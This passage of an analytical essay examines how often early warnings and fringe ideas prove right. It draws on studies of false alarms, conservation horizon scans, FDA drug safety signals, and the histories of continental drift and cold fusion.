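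The other case was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Gelman had worked on a large radon project in the 1990s. Green and Armstrong had scored this warning −1 as well, and he asked whether they were claiming that radon in the home saves lives. The usual estimate is that radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States, though a few people believe it saves lives. He also doubted that the government's response had been harmful. The Environmental Protection Agency advised people to test their houses and fix any with high readings, and Gelman guessed that most observers would say this had saved lives at a reasonable cost. A commenter named Phil rescored radon at +1 and called the net effect of the policies uncertain.

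Gelman also questioned the comparison of global warming with wiring and radon, which could harm only a limited number of people even if the worst fears were right. The warnings about global warming involve flooded countries and melting ice caps. He was open to learning about large risks from small ones, but only if the analysis accounted for the difference in scale. He advised scrapping the project and starting again.

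Neither Green nor Armstrong replied in the comments under his post. In their 2014 chapter, they give the same totals and do not mention him. They also forecast that global temperatures will stay within half a degree of the 2013 average for a century, and say there is no need to worry about climate change. Hansen and Tickner scored global warming, one of their 88 cases, as a real risk. Two of the critics' books had called it a false alarm.

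### The same warnings under different rules

Several warnings appear both in Hansen and Tickner's list and in Green and Armstrong's, though the entries don't always describe quite the same claim.

| Warning | Hansen and Tickner | Green and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Real risk | Not accurate |
| DDT | Real risk | Not accurate |
| Mercury in fish | Real risk | Not accurate |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Real risk | Not accurate |
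| Radon in homes | Real risk | Wrong direction |
| Electrical wiring and electromagnetic fields | Unresolved | Wrong direction |
| Mobile phones or phone towers | Unresolved | Not accurate |
| Fluoride in drinking water | Unregulated alarm | Not accurate |

Two people could look at the same evidence on acid rain and score the warning in opposite ways. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. In 1996 a US government research programme reported that most forest ecosystems were not then known to be harmed. But it found damage to some very sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east, and warned that the harm might spread if pollution did not fall. Hansen and Tickner scored the risk as real because some forests had been harmed. A researcher who asked whether acid rain was killing forests across the country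 could have read the same report and called the warning exaggerated.

**DDT** involves at least two warnings. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson wrote about damage to wildlife as well as danger to people. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the alarm covered other species, but they title the case "DDT and cancer" and record the outcome only for people. They say that DDT turned out to do people no harm, and that millions died of malaria and other mosquito-borne diseases. Hansen and Tickner list the case as "DDT and malaria" and call it a real risk. The two scores don't directly contradict each other, because a chemical can be bad for birds and useful against mosquitoes. A count that gives DDT a single score has to ignore part of Carson's warning or combine the parts somehow.

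The two lists refer to different warnings about mercury in fish. Hansen and Tickner took the case from Mazur, whose warnings end in 1971. Green and Armstrong date theirs to 2004, when the worry was about small doses and children's developing brains. Green defended the score in The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, arguing that officials had taken the known effects of high doses and assumed that low doses must be harmful too. In Japan, where people eat a lot of fish, 74% of women of childbearing age have more mercury in their blood than the "at risk" level, and he said there was no evidence that the Japanese were mentally deficient. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), which Green co-wrote, adds that studies had found only benefits from eating a lot of fish, including higher intelligence at age four.

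Green's argument is a weak test of the warning. Fish contains nutrients that are good for the brain, so mercury could do some damage even if children who eat fish benefit overall. A loss of a point or two of IQ also wouldn't make a nation look deficient. The argument is better evidence that officials shouldn't frighten mothers away from fish than that mercury at these levels is harmless.

**Electromagnetic fields** received three different scores from people who largely agreed about the evidence. None of them thought anyone had shown that power lines cause cancer. Hansen and Tickner called the case unresolved because they wanted high confidence that there was no harm. Gelman gave it 0, reasoning that most experts saw no effect, and Green and Armstrong gave it −1.

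Hansen and Tickner side with the critics most clearly on saccharin, but whether it counts as a false alarm also depends on the scoring rule. The experiments were sound, and the rats did get cancer. Hansen and Tickner say that nobody in 1977 could have known that the mechanism would prove irrelevant to humans. The warning might have scored well if judged on its quality when regulators acted on it, but judged by what later research showed, it was a false alarm.

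Mazur's result holds up fairly well when Hansen and Tickner's scores replace his own. They cite him as a source for seven of their 88 cases, which suggests that he counted those seven among his 13 false alarms. They scored two of them, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks, and a third, the cranberry scare, as unresolved. Reclassifying the two real risks would raise his share of valid warnings from 58% to 65%, or to 68% if the cranberry scare also proved justified.

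Green and Armstrong's total is much more fragile. Hansen and Tickner scored acid rain, ozone depletion, radon, mercury in fish, and second-hand smoke and lung cancer as real risks. Adding leaded petrol and asbestos makes seven vindicated warnings out of 26, or 27%. This count keeps Green and Armstrong's choice of cases and all their other verdicts, including the one on DDT. It is still well below Mazur's figure, perhaps because Green and Armstrong looked for forecasts of catastrophe, while Mazur counted any warning that rested on a real threat to health. A prediction of mass famine is harder to vindicate than a claim that a drug causes birth defects.

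### Warnings that nobody can settle yet

A researcher can leave out an unresolved case, force it into one group or the other, or report a range. Hansen and Tickner kept such cases separate, so we can calculate how much they could change the result. If all 32 unresolved risks turned out to be real, the number of real risks would rise from 28 to 60, or from 32% of the list to 68%.

The range for false alarms is wider still, from 5% to 68%, and citing only "four out of 88" hides it. Hansen and Tickner's four cases are a minimum, because their definition leaves out alarms on which no government acted. If every case they did not score as a real risk proved to be a false alarm in the ordinary sense, there would be 60, or 68%. Neither end is plausible, because the upper one would require 32 open questions to have the same answer and the lower one leaves out the MMR scare.

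Green and Armstrong said they kept only cases whose outcomes were known, but they did not apply this rule strictly. They dated the alarm over mobile phone towers to 2008 and had scored it by March 2011, though cancers can take decades to develop. According to the reviews that Hansen and Tickner consulted two years later, there was still too little information about people who had used mobile phones for more than ten years. A warning about long-term harm will look wrong at first even if it is right, so scoring it after three years largely decides the result in advance.

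Under Hansen and Tickner's scores, three of the 26 alarms are unresolved: electrical wiring, mobile phones and mad cow disease. If the 16 scored as false alarms really were false, the share of vindicated warnings would be between 27% (seven of 26) and 38% (ten of 26).

### When people heed the warning

Many warnings are about harm that will happen unless people act. If people act and the harm doesn't happen, the warning may have been right and the action may have worked, or there may never have been any danger. Y2K is hard to classify for the same reason.

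Nitrites in bacon are a clearer case. Manufacturers use them to prevent botulism, but scientists found in the 1970s that nitrites can turn into nitrosamines, which cause cancer. The American Council on Science and Health listed this as an unfounded scare. The US Department of Agriculture decided against a ban, which might have brought back botulism, but in 1978 it required bacon to contain less nitrite and an added ingredient, related to vitamin C, that blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable nitrosamines. Meat producers also changed their other recipes, and the nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level.

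Finding little to fear in bacon today doesn't show that the earlier warning was false. The hazard had a known chemical cause, and inspectors could measure it before and after the change. Similarly, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. People who believed that warning would have expected the phase-out to prevent a disaster, so the absence of one isn't evidence against them.

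This reasoning is easy to abuse, because people can excuse almost any failed prediction by saying that somebody took precautions. A useful check is whether the harm reached people the precautions did not protect. In 1976 the US government planned to vaccinate about 200 million Americans against swine flu. Officials stopped at 40 million, after some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disease. If the vaccine had prevented an epidemic, the flu should have spread among unvaccinated Americans or in other countries. It did not appear anywhere in the world that winter, so the vaccine was not the reason there was no epidemic.

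Where no such comparison exists, it is best to treat the heeded warning as unresolved and let it widen the range. Leaving such warnings out would make forecasters look worse the more often people heeded their sound warnings. Counting them all as vindicated would be just as misleading, because a false alarm that frightened people into acting would count as a success.

### Phones and fluoride since 2013

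Evidence published since 2013 has shifted at least two of the scores. Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed studies of radio waves and cancer in people for the World Health Organization, and reported in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain tumours. They found no increase among people who had used phones for ten years or more. Hansen and Tickner had called the case unresolved because evidence on such long-term use was missing. The matter isn't quite closed, because a 2025 review of animal experiments by Meike Mevissen and colleagues found strong evidence of tumours in male rats. But tumours in rats also led regulators to wrongly suspect saccharin, and the human evidence on phones now points fairly clearly to a false alarm.

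Even so, this might not add a fifth case to Hansen and Tickner's four. They would have to classify the cancer fear as an unregulated alarm, like the MMR scare, if no regulator had restricted phones because of it.

Concerns about fluoride have gained some support. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre of drinking water tend to have lower IQs. American towns that add fluoride aim for 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the programme found too little evidence to say whether that amount does any harm. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025.

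Hansen and Tickner's label, "unregulated alarm", is therefore out of date. By their rules fluoride is now an unresolved case, and if the fear about ordinary doses proves groundless, the bans would make it a regulatory false positive. It is less clear whether Green and Armstrong should change their score. They list the alarm only as "health effects", dated 1945. A finding about children's IQ some eighty years later could vindicate that alarm or be a new warning about the same chemical. A vague warning has more chances to come true, so a strict scorer would want to know what people predicted in 1945.

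### Controversies are not marginal concerns

Mazur's total is the most useful of the three as a base rate, because he used Lawless's list instead of choosing the cases himself and waited long enough to learn how most of them turned out. But a new marginal concern shouldn't be given a 58% chance of being right, because Lawless had collected warnings that were already public controversies. The other two counts are also limited to prominent alarms. Hansen and Tickner could find a case only if it was prominent enough for a critic to attack it in print. Green and Armstrong required experts, politicians and the media to have endorsed an alarm, which excludes marginal concerns by definition.

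Some of the warnings had once been marginal, but none of the researchers counted the marginal warnings that never attracted attention, and there could be far more of those. Suppose people raise 200 marginal concerns and ten are right. Six of the ten become public controversies because evidence for them accumulates and scientists take them up. Only four of the other 190 do. A researcher who studies the resulting ten controversies will find that 60% of the warnings were valid, although only 5% of the original concerns were.

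The bias could also run the other way, if newspapers prefer frightening stories to true ones and sound but dull warnings never reach the public. These three studies don't show which effect is larger. To find out, a researcher would need a list of concerns recorded while they were still obscure.

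## Concerns listed before their outcome was known

Conservation scientists have made such lists since 2009. Every year a panel picks 15 little-known developments that could affect wildlife and publishes them in the journal *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. Ten years after the first list, some of the panel's members judged what had become of all 15 developments on it.

A prospective list, written before anyone knows the outcomes, is better evidence than a collection of past cases because it keeps the concerns that were never vindicated. It also preserves their original wording, so a scorer has less room to decide later that a vague worry was right. Every concern has the same ten years to be vindicated, which avoids a bias towards quick successes.

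### How the panel chose 15 issues

The scans grew out of a failure to warn about biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote them, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that the episode haunted them because it seemed they could have foreseen the problem if they had been looking.

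Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, describe how they made the first list. The 23 authors included academics, civil servants, staff of conservation charities and a representative of the insurance market Lloyd's. They worked in stages:

1. Each member proposed between one and four issues, alone or after asking colleagues. This produced 61.
2. Everyone scored every issue from 1 to 10. A high score meant "poorly known and potentially important". A low one meant that the issue was either well known or fairly unimportant.
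3. The scores gave a shortlist of 35, and members rescued another six that they thought deserved discussion.
4. The panel met in Cambridge in September 2009 to discuss the 41. Two members had prepared a critical assessment of each.
5. Everyone scored the issues again, and the 15 with the highest averages made the list. After some emails, the panel dropped one and took the next in line.

The resulting list included tiny fragments of plastic in the sea, silver nanoparticles washing out of treated clothes, and meat grown from animal cells, which at the time cost at least $10,000 a kilogram. It also included volcanoes under melting ice sheets and foreign governments buying up farmland in poor countries.

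Most of these concerns were marginal because few conservationists paid attention to them. But the panel was looking for issues that its colleagues had overlooked, rather than ones they had considered and dismissed. Concerns that experts have already rejected might be vindicated less often.

### What became of the 15

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten Years On*, traced each of the 15 issues through the scientific literature and the news media. They judged that five had become much more important, including microplastics, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to monitor the environment. Six had developed moderately, three had not emerged, and one had had little effect. The issues that did not grow in importance included changes in the bacteria that remove nitrogen from coastal waters.

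Five out of 15 is 33%. If the issues were a random sample of what such a panel might choose, the true share would probably be between 15% and 58% (the 95% interval). That range is too wide to tell whether such a panel is usually wrong or is right slightly more often than not.

The organisers Sutherland and Ockendon described the result more favourably on the blog, writing that almost all the issues had increased in importance. This is only true if moderate development counts, and even then the figure is 11 out of 15, or 73%. The review also counted how many of 12 conservation organisations were working on each issue. That number rose for nine issues (60%) and fell for six.

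Eight of the nine people who wrote the review had helped choose the original list, so they were largely assessing their own work. They did report failures, and they found little sign in ten years of scans that the topics followed the panel members' expertise. Still, "moderate" is an easy grade to give, and outsiders might have given it less often.

A bigger problem is that the reviewers judged "salience and effects" together, although salience is closer to acceptance than to vindication. In 2009 the panel wrote that the effects of microplastics on wildlife were poorly understood but that the potential for toxicity was considerable. A surge of papers and news stories shows that scientists and journalists came to take the subject seriously. Judging whether the panel was right about toxicity requires separate evidence of how much the particles harm wild animals.

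The list itself may have added to the attention its issues received. A biologist who read about microplastics in a prominent journal might have decided to study them, and the resulting paper would have counted towards the issue's success. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues accept in a later scan, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, that they can't tell whether listing an issue changed what happened to it.

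Some of the 15 issues were also opportunities. The panel hoped that people with mobile phones would record bird calls and photograph rare species, and saw no danger in it. Synthetic meat was also mostly an opportunity because it could free land from livestock, although the panel noted that some vegetation depends on grazing. Both were among the five issues that showed a major increase. The other 13 issues all carried at least some threat, and three of them (23%) showed a major increase.

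### Issues that were already under way, and issues that never came

The panel was more certain about some issues than others. Lionfish from the Indian and Pacific Oceans had already spread through most of the northern Caribbean by 2009. The Bahamas had more than 390 per hectare, compared with about 80 in the Red Sea, where they are native. On experimental reefs, young lionfish had cut the number of native fish joining the population by nearly 80%, but how much damage they would do on natural reefs was still unknown. Sutherland and Ockendon use lionfish as their example of a good issue because the most successful issues tend to be specific. An invasion that biologists can already measure is also much more likely to matter ten years later than a theoretical danger.

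The warning about **nitrogen** rested on much less evidence. Bacteria in the mud of estuaries normally convert nitrogen from sewage and fertiliser into harmless gas. In Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island, researchers found that the mud had started adding nitrogen to the water instead. The panel worried that the same thing might be happening in other estuaries and that the nitrogen was reaching the open ocean. The issue did not grow, which may mean that other estuaries are fine or that few people have looked, and a measure based on papers and news can't distinguish between these explanations.

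Volcanoes under the ice are even harder to score. An eruption broke through the West Antarctic ice sheet about 2,200 years ago, and the panel expected thinner ice to make another breakthrough more likely, but said nobody could predict when. Ten years without a breakthrough are almost no evidence against this kind of warning, so it should be counted as unresolved, however little attention it has received.

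Sutherland and colleagues wrote in the original scan that their aim was "not to predict the future", and that some of the issues might never hinder conservation. So an issue that failed to emerge is not quite a false alarm. The 33% is the share of informed suspicions that became important, which is a higher bar than deserving a look, though not as high as being right.

### The later lists

The scans are cheap, with an annual budget of £9,000, and other groups have copied the method for subjects from invasive species to Antarctic research. Several conservation lists are now old enough to score. Each annual list has 15 issues, so scoring even five more lists would bring the total to 90 and narrow the interval a good deal.

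The panel looks back at one old list every year but no longer gives a verdict on every item. In *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2022*, Sutherland, Atkinson and colleagues discuss three issues from the 2012 list. Tundra fires had become more frequent and severe. Graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, was used in more products but was not yet everywhere. Deep-sea mining seemed close, and the panel put it on the new list and warned that it might begin in 2023. According to the 2026 scan, commercial mining had still not started.

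The stated aim of the look-back at the 2015 list was to summarise the issues the panel had identified correctly. It counts electric cars as a development that far exceeded projections, because the panel had thought 2% of passenger cars might be electric by 2020 and about 5% of those sold that year were. But most cars on the road are years old, so the electric share of sales can be much higher than the electric share of all cars, and the projection may not have been too low.

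The 2016 list is more interesting here because Sutherland, Broad and colleagues included artificial superintelligence among the 15 issues in *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016*. Ten years later Sutherland and colleagues reported that it had "undergone a rapid development", citing conservationists' current use of AI to identify species, analyse recordings and make maps. These tools are not superintelligence, although AI has advanced enormously since 2016. The panel had also asked whether anyone was considering the environment in developing superintelligence, and the growth of AI doesn't answer that question.

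Another issue from 2016 was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, where melting sea ice was opening new waters. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bars such fishing for at least 16 years. As with the ozone layer, the lack of harm isn't evidence against the warning, but it also doesn't show how much fishing would have happened without the agreement.

The panel discussed only six of the 15 issues from 2016, and readers don't know how the other nine fared. These look-backs are therefore selective, like a list of famous vindications, even though the issues were listed in advance. Only the first list has a full set of results.

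### Drug safety signals

A much longer list comes from medicine. After a drug goes on sale in the United States, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the reports suggest that a drug may be causing harm, the FDA publishes this as a potential safety signal before it has decided whether the drug is to blame.

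Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, followed up all 603 signals that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them. It acted on 322 of those (78%) and took no action on the other 91. Nearly every action included a change to the drug's label, and 59 included a public communication.

That rate excludes the 190 signals the FDA had not yet resolved. If none of them led to action, the final rate would be 53%, and if all did, 85%. The FDA had resolved 93% of the signals that were at least three years old, so most of this gap should close with time.

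Dhodapkar and colleagues then checked whether other research supported the FDA's decisions. They searched for research on each of the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015 and found 1,712 publications. About 70% of these were case reports or case series, which describe one patient or a few and can seldom show that a drug caused the harm. The FDA had resolved 76 of the signals, and 57 of those had relevant published research. For 17 of those 57 (30%), at least one study supported the FDA's action. The agency's Sentinel programme, which looks for side effects in large medical databases, had published relevant assessments for only four signals, and none of them supported the FDA's action.

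The same list therefore gives a high rate by one test and a low rate by another, much as the conservation list does:

| List | Test | Number that passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 conservation issues | At least moderate development | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| 2009 conservation issues | More organisations working on it | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| 2009 conservation issues | Major increase in importance | 5 of 15 | 33% |
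| FDA signals, 2008–2019 | FDA acted on a resolved signal | 322 of 413 | 78% |
| FDA signals, 2014–2015 | Published research supported the FDA's decision | 17 of 57 | 30% |

Neither the 78% nor the 30% is the share of signals that were true, so neither shows whether early warnings usually prove right. A sensible regulator will sometimes add a warning on suspicion, because a label change is a small burden and may protect patients. Some of those suspicions will be wrong, and the resulting warnings would be regulatory false positives in Hansen and Tickner's sense.

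The lower figure may instead be too low, because a concern that was never confirmed can still be correct. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* leaves open whether the FDA had good evidence that it did not publish or should have investigated further. Some side effects are also too rare for ordinary studies to detect, and *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* points out that reports from doctors and patients may be the only source of information about them. However, Dhodapkar and colleagues also counted studies that found no link as support when that matched the FDA's decision. The 17 cases may therefore include some in which the FDA rightly did nothing, which would leave fewer than 17 confirmed harms.

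For a marginal concern, the 30% is the more useful warning. Official action shows that an institution accepted a concern, and institutions accept some concerns because acting on them is easy. Even in medicine, with thousands of researchers and good records, independent confirmation existed for fewer than a third of the decisions studied.

### What expert screening does to the rate

Experts had screened both lists before anyone counted them. Under the standard definition, a link counts as a drug safety signal only if someone has judged it likely enough "to justify verificatory action". *Five years of safety profile of bevacizumab* explains that clinical reviewers at the FDA read the reports before the agency pursues a potential safety issue.

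Reviewers can dismiss most of the safety alerts they check. In a European pilot study, researchers used a statistical search to look for possible side effects in the records of British family doctors, and reviewed about 500 alerts. They closed more than 400 at the first check, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*. The FDA recently tried similar searches on three drugs in its Sentinel database, and its reviewers judged that none of the alerts was a new signal.

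Suppose reviewers pass 100 of 500 alerts, and 30 of those turn out to be real side effects. Eight of the 400 alerts they close also turn out to be real. Counting only the alerts that passed gives a rate of 30%, but the rate for all 500 is 38 in 500, or 7.6%.

In this example, 79% of the real side effects passed the review but only 15% of the false ones did, so passing has a likelihood ratio of about 5. An unreviewed alert still has about an 8% chance of being real.

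The conservation panel kept 15 of its 61 issues, and the review followed only those 15, of which 5 earned the top grade. If none of the other 46 would have earned it, the rate for all 61 was 8%. If the panel chose no better than chance, the rate was about 33%. The true rate is probably between the two, but this range is rough because the panel also marked issues down for being well known, and some of those may have become very important. Following up the other 46 would show how good the panel's judgement was and test screening better than anything in the review.

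Even the 61 issues had already been filtered, since each came from a specialist who could propose no more than four and had a reputation to protect. For the 2026 scan, the panel consulted about 700 people and received 96 submissions. It then removed some for being out of scope or too familiar, including issues that more than 55% of the members had already heard of. An unusual worry from somebody with no standing in the field would probably never have reached the first vote.

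The choice of experts matters too. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that its issues differed substantially from those of a similar exercise in 2017, probably in part because the later panel was more diverse. The success rate of one panel's list therefore depends partly on who was on the panel, and it may not hold for concerns that other people picked.

A panel that wants surprising issues may prefer an unlikely danger with huge consequences to a likely one that everyone has heard of, which would lower its success rate. Sutherland and Ockendon say that they balance novelty against "a realistic chance" that an issue will materialise, so the 33% reflects both aims. A panel asked only for the most likely threats would presumably have had a higher success rate.

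Most marginal concerns have not had comparable scrutiny. Typically the people who propose them also judge their plausibility, and nobody is assigned to argue the other side. Mazur's controversies had at least attracted critics, two assigned assessors had examined each conservation issue, and a regulator had judged the drug signals worth checking. A concern that hasn't been tested in a similar way should start with a probability well below the rates in these lists, perhaps below 10% if the experts who screened the listed concerns were good at it.

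Defenders of marginal concerns can reply that the experts may not have been good at telling true concerns from false ones. Reviewers of drug alerts see hundreds of cases and can learn from their mistakes. They know, for instance, that people who take a heart drug will report heart trouble whether or not the drug caused it. Nobody has had that kind of practice with unprecedented dangers. If experts approve true and false concerns of that kind about equally often, their approval has a likelihood ratio near 1, and lacking it makes a concern only slightly less likely to be true.

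That reply weakens the case for a low starting probability without justifying a high one. If experts can't tell true concerns from false ones, the concerns they approved turn out true at the same rate as all the concerns they looked at, and 23% or 33% would still be a generous starting point for a concern that no expert had thought worth nominating. A concern that experts have examined and turned down should start lower still, unless there is reason to think they would have turned it down even if it were true.

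## Scientific theories that left the fringe and those that stayed

In *Fringe Theories* (2024), the philosopher Laura Gradowski thinks that experts often reject true ideas. She points out that several theories now in textbooks were ridiculed at first, and argues that scientists who find a claim absurd should be much more willing to let others investigate it. Most of her examples are theories about nature rather than warnings of danger. But most experts reject both fringe theories and marginal concerns, so the history of science may show how often they are wrong to do so.

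### What makes a theory fringe

Academics often use "fringe" to mean obviously false. On that definition the success rate of fringe theories would be zero before anyone had counted. Some enthusiasts use the word to mean pioneering, which would push the rate towards 100%. Gradowski defines the fringe without reference to who is right, using three measures:

- **Sociological:** how far the theory is absent from the peer-reviewed journals of its field.
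- **Cognitive:** whether it concentrates on anomalies, meaning observations that accepted theories don't explain well, or reinterprets known facts through unconventional concepts.
- **Normative:** how many scientific norms it breaks. She lists seven, including consistency with established theories, a plausible mechanism, controlled experiments and a proposer with relevant training.

A theory can be fringe by these measures in one decade and mainstream in another, so a researcher could in principle count how many fringe theories become mainstream. But Gradowski doesn't say how to weigh the measures or where the fringe begins, so two researchers using her definition could compile different lists.

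She asks scientists for tolerance, which at a minimum means not obstructing people who want to study a theory. Tolerance doesn't require believing the theory, and she says it shouldn't require more money either, because fringe researchers usually fund their own work. People who want funders to invest in marginal ideas are therefore asking for more than she argues for.

### The argument from theories that succeeded

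Gradowski describes about 16 ideas that scientists mocked or ignored and accepted much later, and infers from them that intolerance delays science and that some of today's fringe theories may be vindicated too. Sailors reported glowing "milky seas" 235 times between 1915 and 1993, but scientists dismissed the reports as hallucinations until researchers found such a sea in old satellite images in 2005. Fifteen journals rejected Lynn Margulis's paper arguing that parts of complex cells descend from free-living bacteria. Specialists dismissed the Golgi body, a structure inside cells, as a staining error for more than half a century.

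The cases don't show how often fringe theories succeed, because she chose ones that had. *Facing the Fringe* (2022), her doctoral dissertation, says fringe theories become mainstream "with such regularity" that scientists urgently need to re-examine their intolerance, which sounds like a claim about frequency. The later paper is more careful, granting that the vast majority of fringe theories seem to fail, or at least haven't yet succeeded, and claiming only that they "can and sometimes do" anticipate revolutions. The abstract of her 2026 version refers to "several theories".

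One of her examples shows how easily failures go uncounted. She credits the astronomers Fred Hoyle and Chandra Wickramasinghe with the once-scorned idea that interstellar dust contains organic matter, and cites their book *Diseases from Space*. The book's main thesis, that epidemics such as influenza arrive from space, is still on the fringe.

Her weaker conclusion, that dismissal is sometimes harmful, has good support, most clearly in the case of handwashing. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining women in labour, and deaths among mothers in his clinic fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Any hospital could have repeated the trial at little expense. Many doctors refused to adopt handwashing for decades, and women died of infections that it would have prevented.

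In other cases it's harder to blame intolerance for the whole delay. Naturalists suggested in the 19th century that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, and a leading biologist called the idea absurd. But Gradowski herself cites six failed attempts to show an effect between 1927 and 1966, and the field seemed far too weak for an animal to detect. In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel published a successful experiment. They used electric coils to turn magnetic north around a cage of robins, and the birds changed the direction in which they tried to migrate. More tolerance might have brought this result sooner, but some of the delay arose because the experiment was difficult. Aghayeva's *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* lists other innocent reasons why scientists overlook good work, such as missing instruments, missing theory and publication somewhere obscure.

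Tolerating fringe theories can also do harm, as Gradowski acknowledges. Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa took seriously the theory that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. By mainstream estimates, hundreds of thousands of people died as a result. She doubts that anyone could yet weigh such harm against the harm done by intolerance of fringe theories in general.

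To the objection that most fringe theories fail, she replies that failure is unsurprising and proves little if scientists refuse to work on them. This is a reasonable defence of an untested theory but a poor one of homeopathy, which treats illness with extreme dilutions of substances that cause similar symptoms. According to course notes from the University of Maryland, homeopathy was probably at least as good as ordinary medicine in the early 19th century, when ordinary medicine was often dangerous. Chemists later worked out how many molecules a given amount of a substance contains, which showed that a remedy probably has no molecules of the original substance left after 12 successive dilutions to one part in 100. Some remedies are diluted 200 times. Homeopathy has also repeatedly failed double-blind trials, despite having had two centuries, a profitable industry and many sympathetic politicians.

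### The case against the fringe

The geologist Steven Dutch took nearly the opposite view in *Notes on the Nature of Fringe Science* (1982), where he sorted scientific ideas into a centre, a frontier and a fringe. He thought the fringe was unimaginative, and that it "hardly ever anticipates real scientific revolutions" and often opposes them. For example, creationists doubted that continents move, as did Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychoanalyst who explained ancient myths by near-collisions between planets.

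Gradowski also quotes two other critics, who look at how support and evidence change over time. Richard Kerr wrote in *Science* in 1980 that in under ten years nearly all earth scientists had come to accept that continents move, while Velikovsky's followers had gained no allies from 18 years of spacecraft visits to Venus. The physicist Robert Park observed that decades pass without a clear photograph of a flying saucer or the Loch Ness monster, and that the evidence "never gets any stronger".

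Dutch's claim depends on how he sorts the ideas. If a rejected theory is moved to the frontier once it succeeds, only failures remain on the fringe, so the fringe could never anticipate a revolution. Continental drift, from his own field, is an awkward case because most northern geologists treated it as a fringe subject in the 1930s. Kerr's comparison similarly depends on the starting date. Drift was accepted quickly counting from the 1960s, but its supporters had been waiting since 1912.

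In 1963, Park's test would have rejected the true theory that birds sense magnetism, which was then a century old and kept failing in experiments. The test can still be useful if true theories usually gain support as instruments improve. Evidence for the monster has not improved in this way, since nobody has produced a good picture of it even though almost everybody now carries a camera.

Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* gives more support to the critics. It argues that total reversals are rare except in young fields that are only starting to test their assumptions, and on questions that politicians and the public care about. The last great reversal in particle physics came in 1957, when physicists found that one of the fundamental forces distinguishes left from right. Older and larger fields usually contain people who already hold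 the minority view, so opinion shifts without the need for outsiders. If this is correct, the success rate of rejected theories should depend heavily on the age of the field, and a single figure for all of science wouldn't mean much.

### Continental drift

**Early evidence.** The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. Others had noticed that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Wegener added that the same fossils, rock formations and mountain ranges are found on both sides of an ocean, and that ancient glaciers left traces in places that are now warm. The usual explanation was that land connecting the continents had sunk. But late 19th-century surveys had found that the ocean floor is dense volcanic rock, unlike the continents, which made sunken land hard to believe in.

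**Objections.** Wegener couldn't explain what force would push a continent through the ocean floor. He also believed that repeated longitude measurements showed Greenland moving west by many metres a year, a rate that turned out to be a measurement error. Some of the resistance had little to do with evidence, and the University of Maryland notes mention hostility to Germans after the First World War and disdain for an outsider. The notes add that geologists who thought the continents didn't move had no proven mechanism either. Geologists in the Southern Hemisphere were more receptive. Most speakers at a 1926 meeting of American petroleum geologists opposed drift, and few people anywhere published on it between 1930 and 1960.

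After the Second World War, ships mapped the ocean floor in detail. Harry Hess suggested that new floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and cooling rock records its direction, so Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned in 1963 that a spreading ridge should have matching magnetic stripes on either side. By 1966 surveys had found them, and most geologists accepted the theory around then. In the 1990s researchers used satellite positioning to measure the motion directly, at a few centimetres a year.

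The question therefore took about 55 years to settle. The accepted theory also differs somewhat from Wegener's. He thought continents ploughed through the ocean floor, but they ride on plates that include it. Whether he counts as right depends on whether the scorer asks if continents move or how they move.

In 1917, five years after Wegener proposed continental drift, a careful observer could have known that the fossils and glaciers needed explaining and that the rival explanation had a serious flaw. But drift had no mechanism, and nobody could test it decisively because the best evidence lay under several kilometres of water. The observer couldn't have known that Wegener was right, but would have had grounds for keeping the question open and little reason to expect a quick answer.

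The last opponents of continental drift became the new fringe. Dutch, in *When Scientists Drift into Pseudoscience*, recalls that around 1970 geology journals published attacks on the theory that ran to more than fifty pages and were so poor that they astonished researchers at Columbia University, where he was a student. He takes this as proof that science doesn't suppress dissent. But these opponents had recently been the majority, and one of them edited one of the journals, advantages that Wegener's supporters lacked in 1930.

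### Cold fusion

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a glass jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, so that the deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode. Some cells seemed to give off more heat than any chemical reaction could, and the two also reported detecting a few neutrons.

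**Objections.** Deuterium nuclei repel each other and normally fuse only at millions of degrees. About half of their known fusion reactions release a neutron, so a cell producing one watt this way would emit roughly a trillion neutrons a second, soon giving anyone working beside it a fatal dose. Fleischmann and Pons reported millions of times too few neutrons for this kind of fusion, so their claim required a new kind of fusion as well as a new way to start it.

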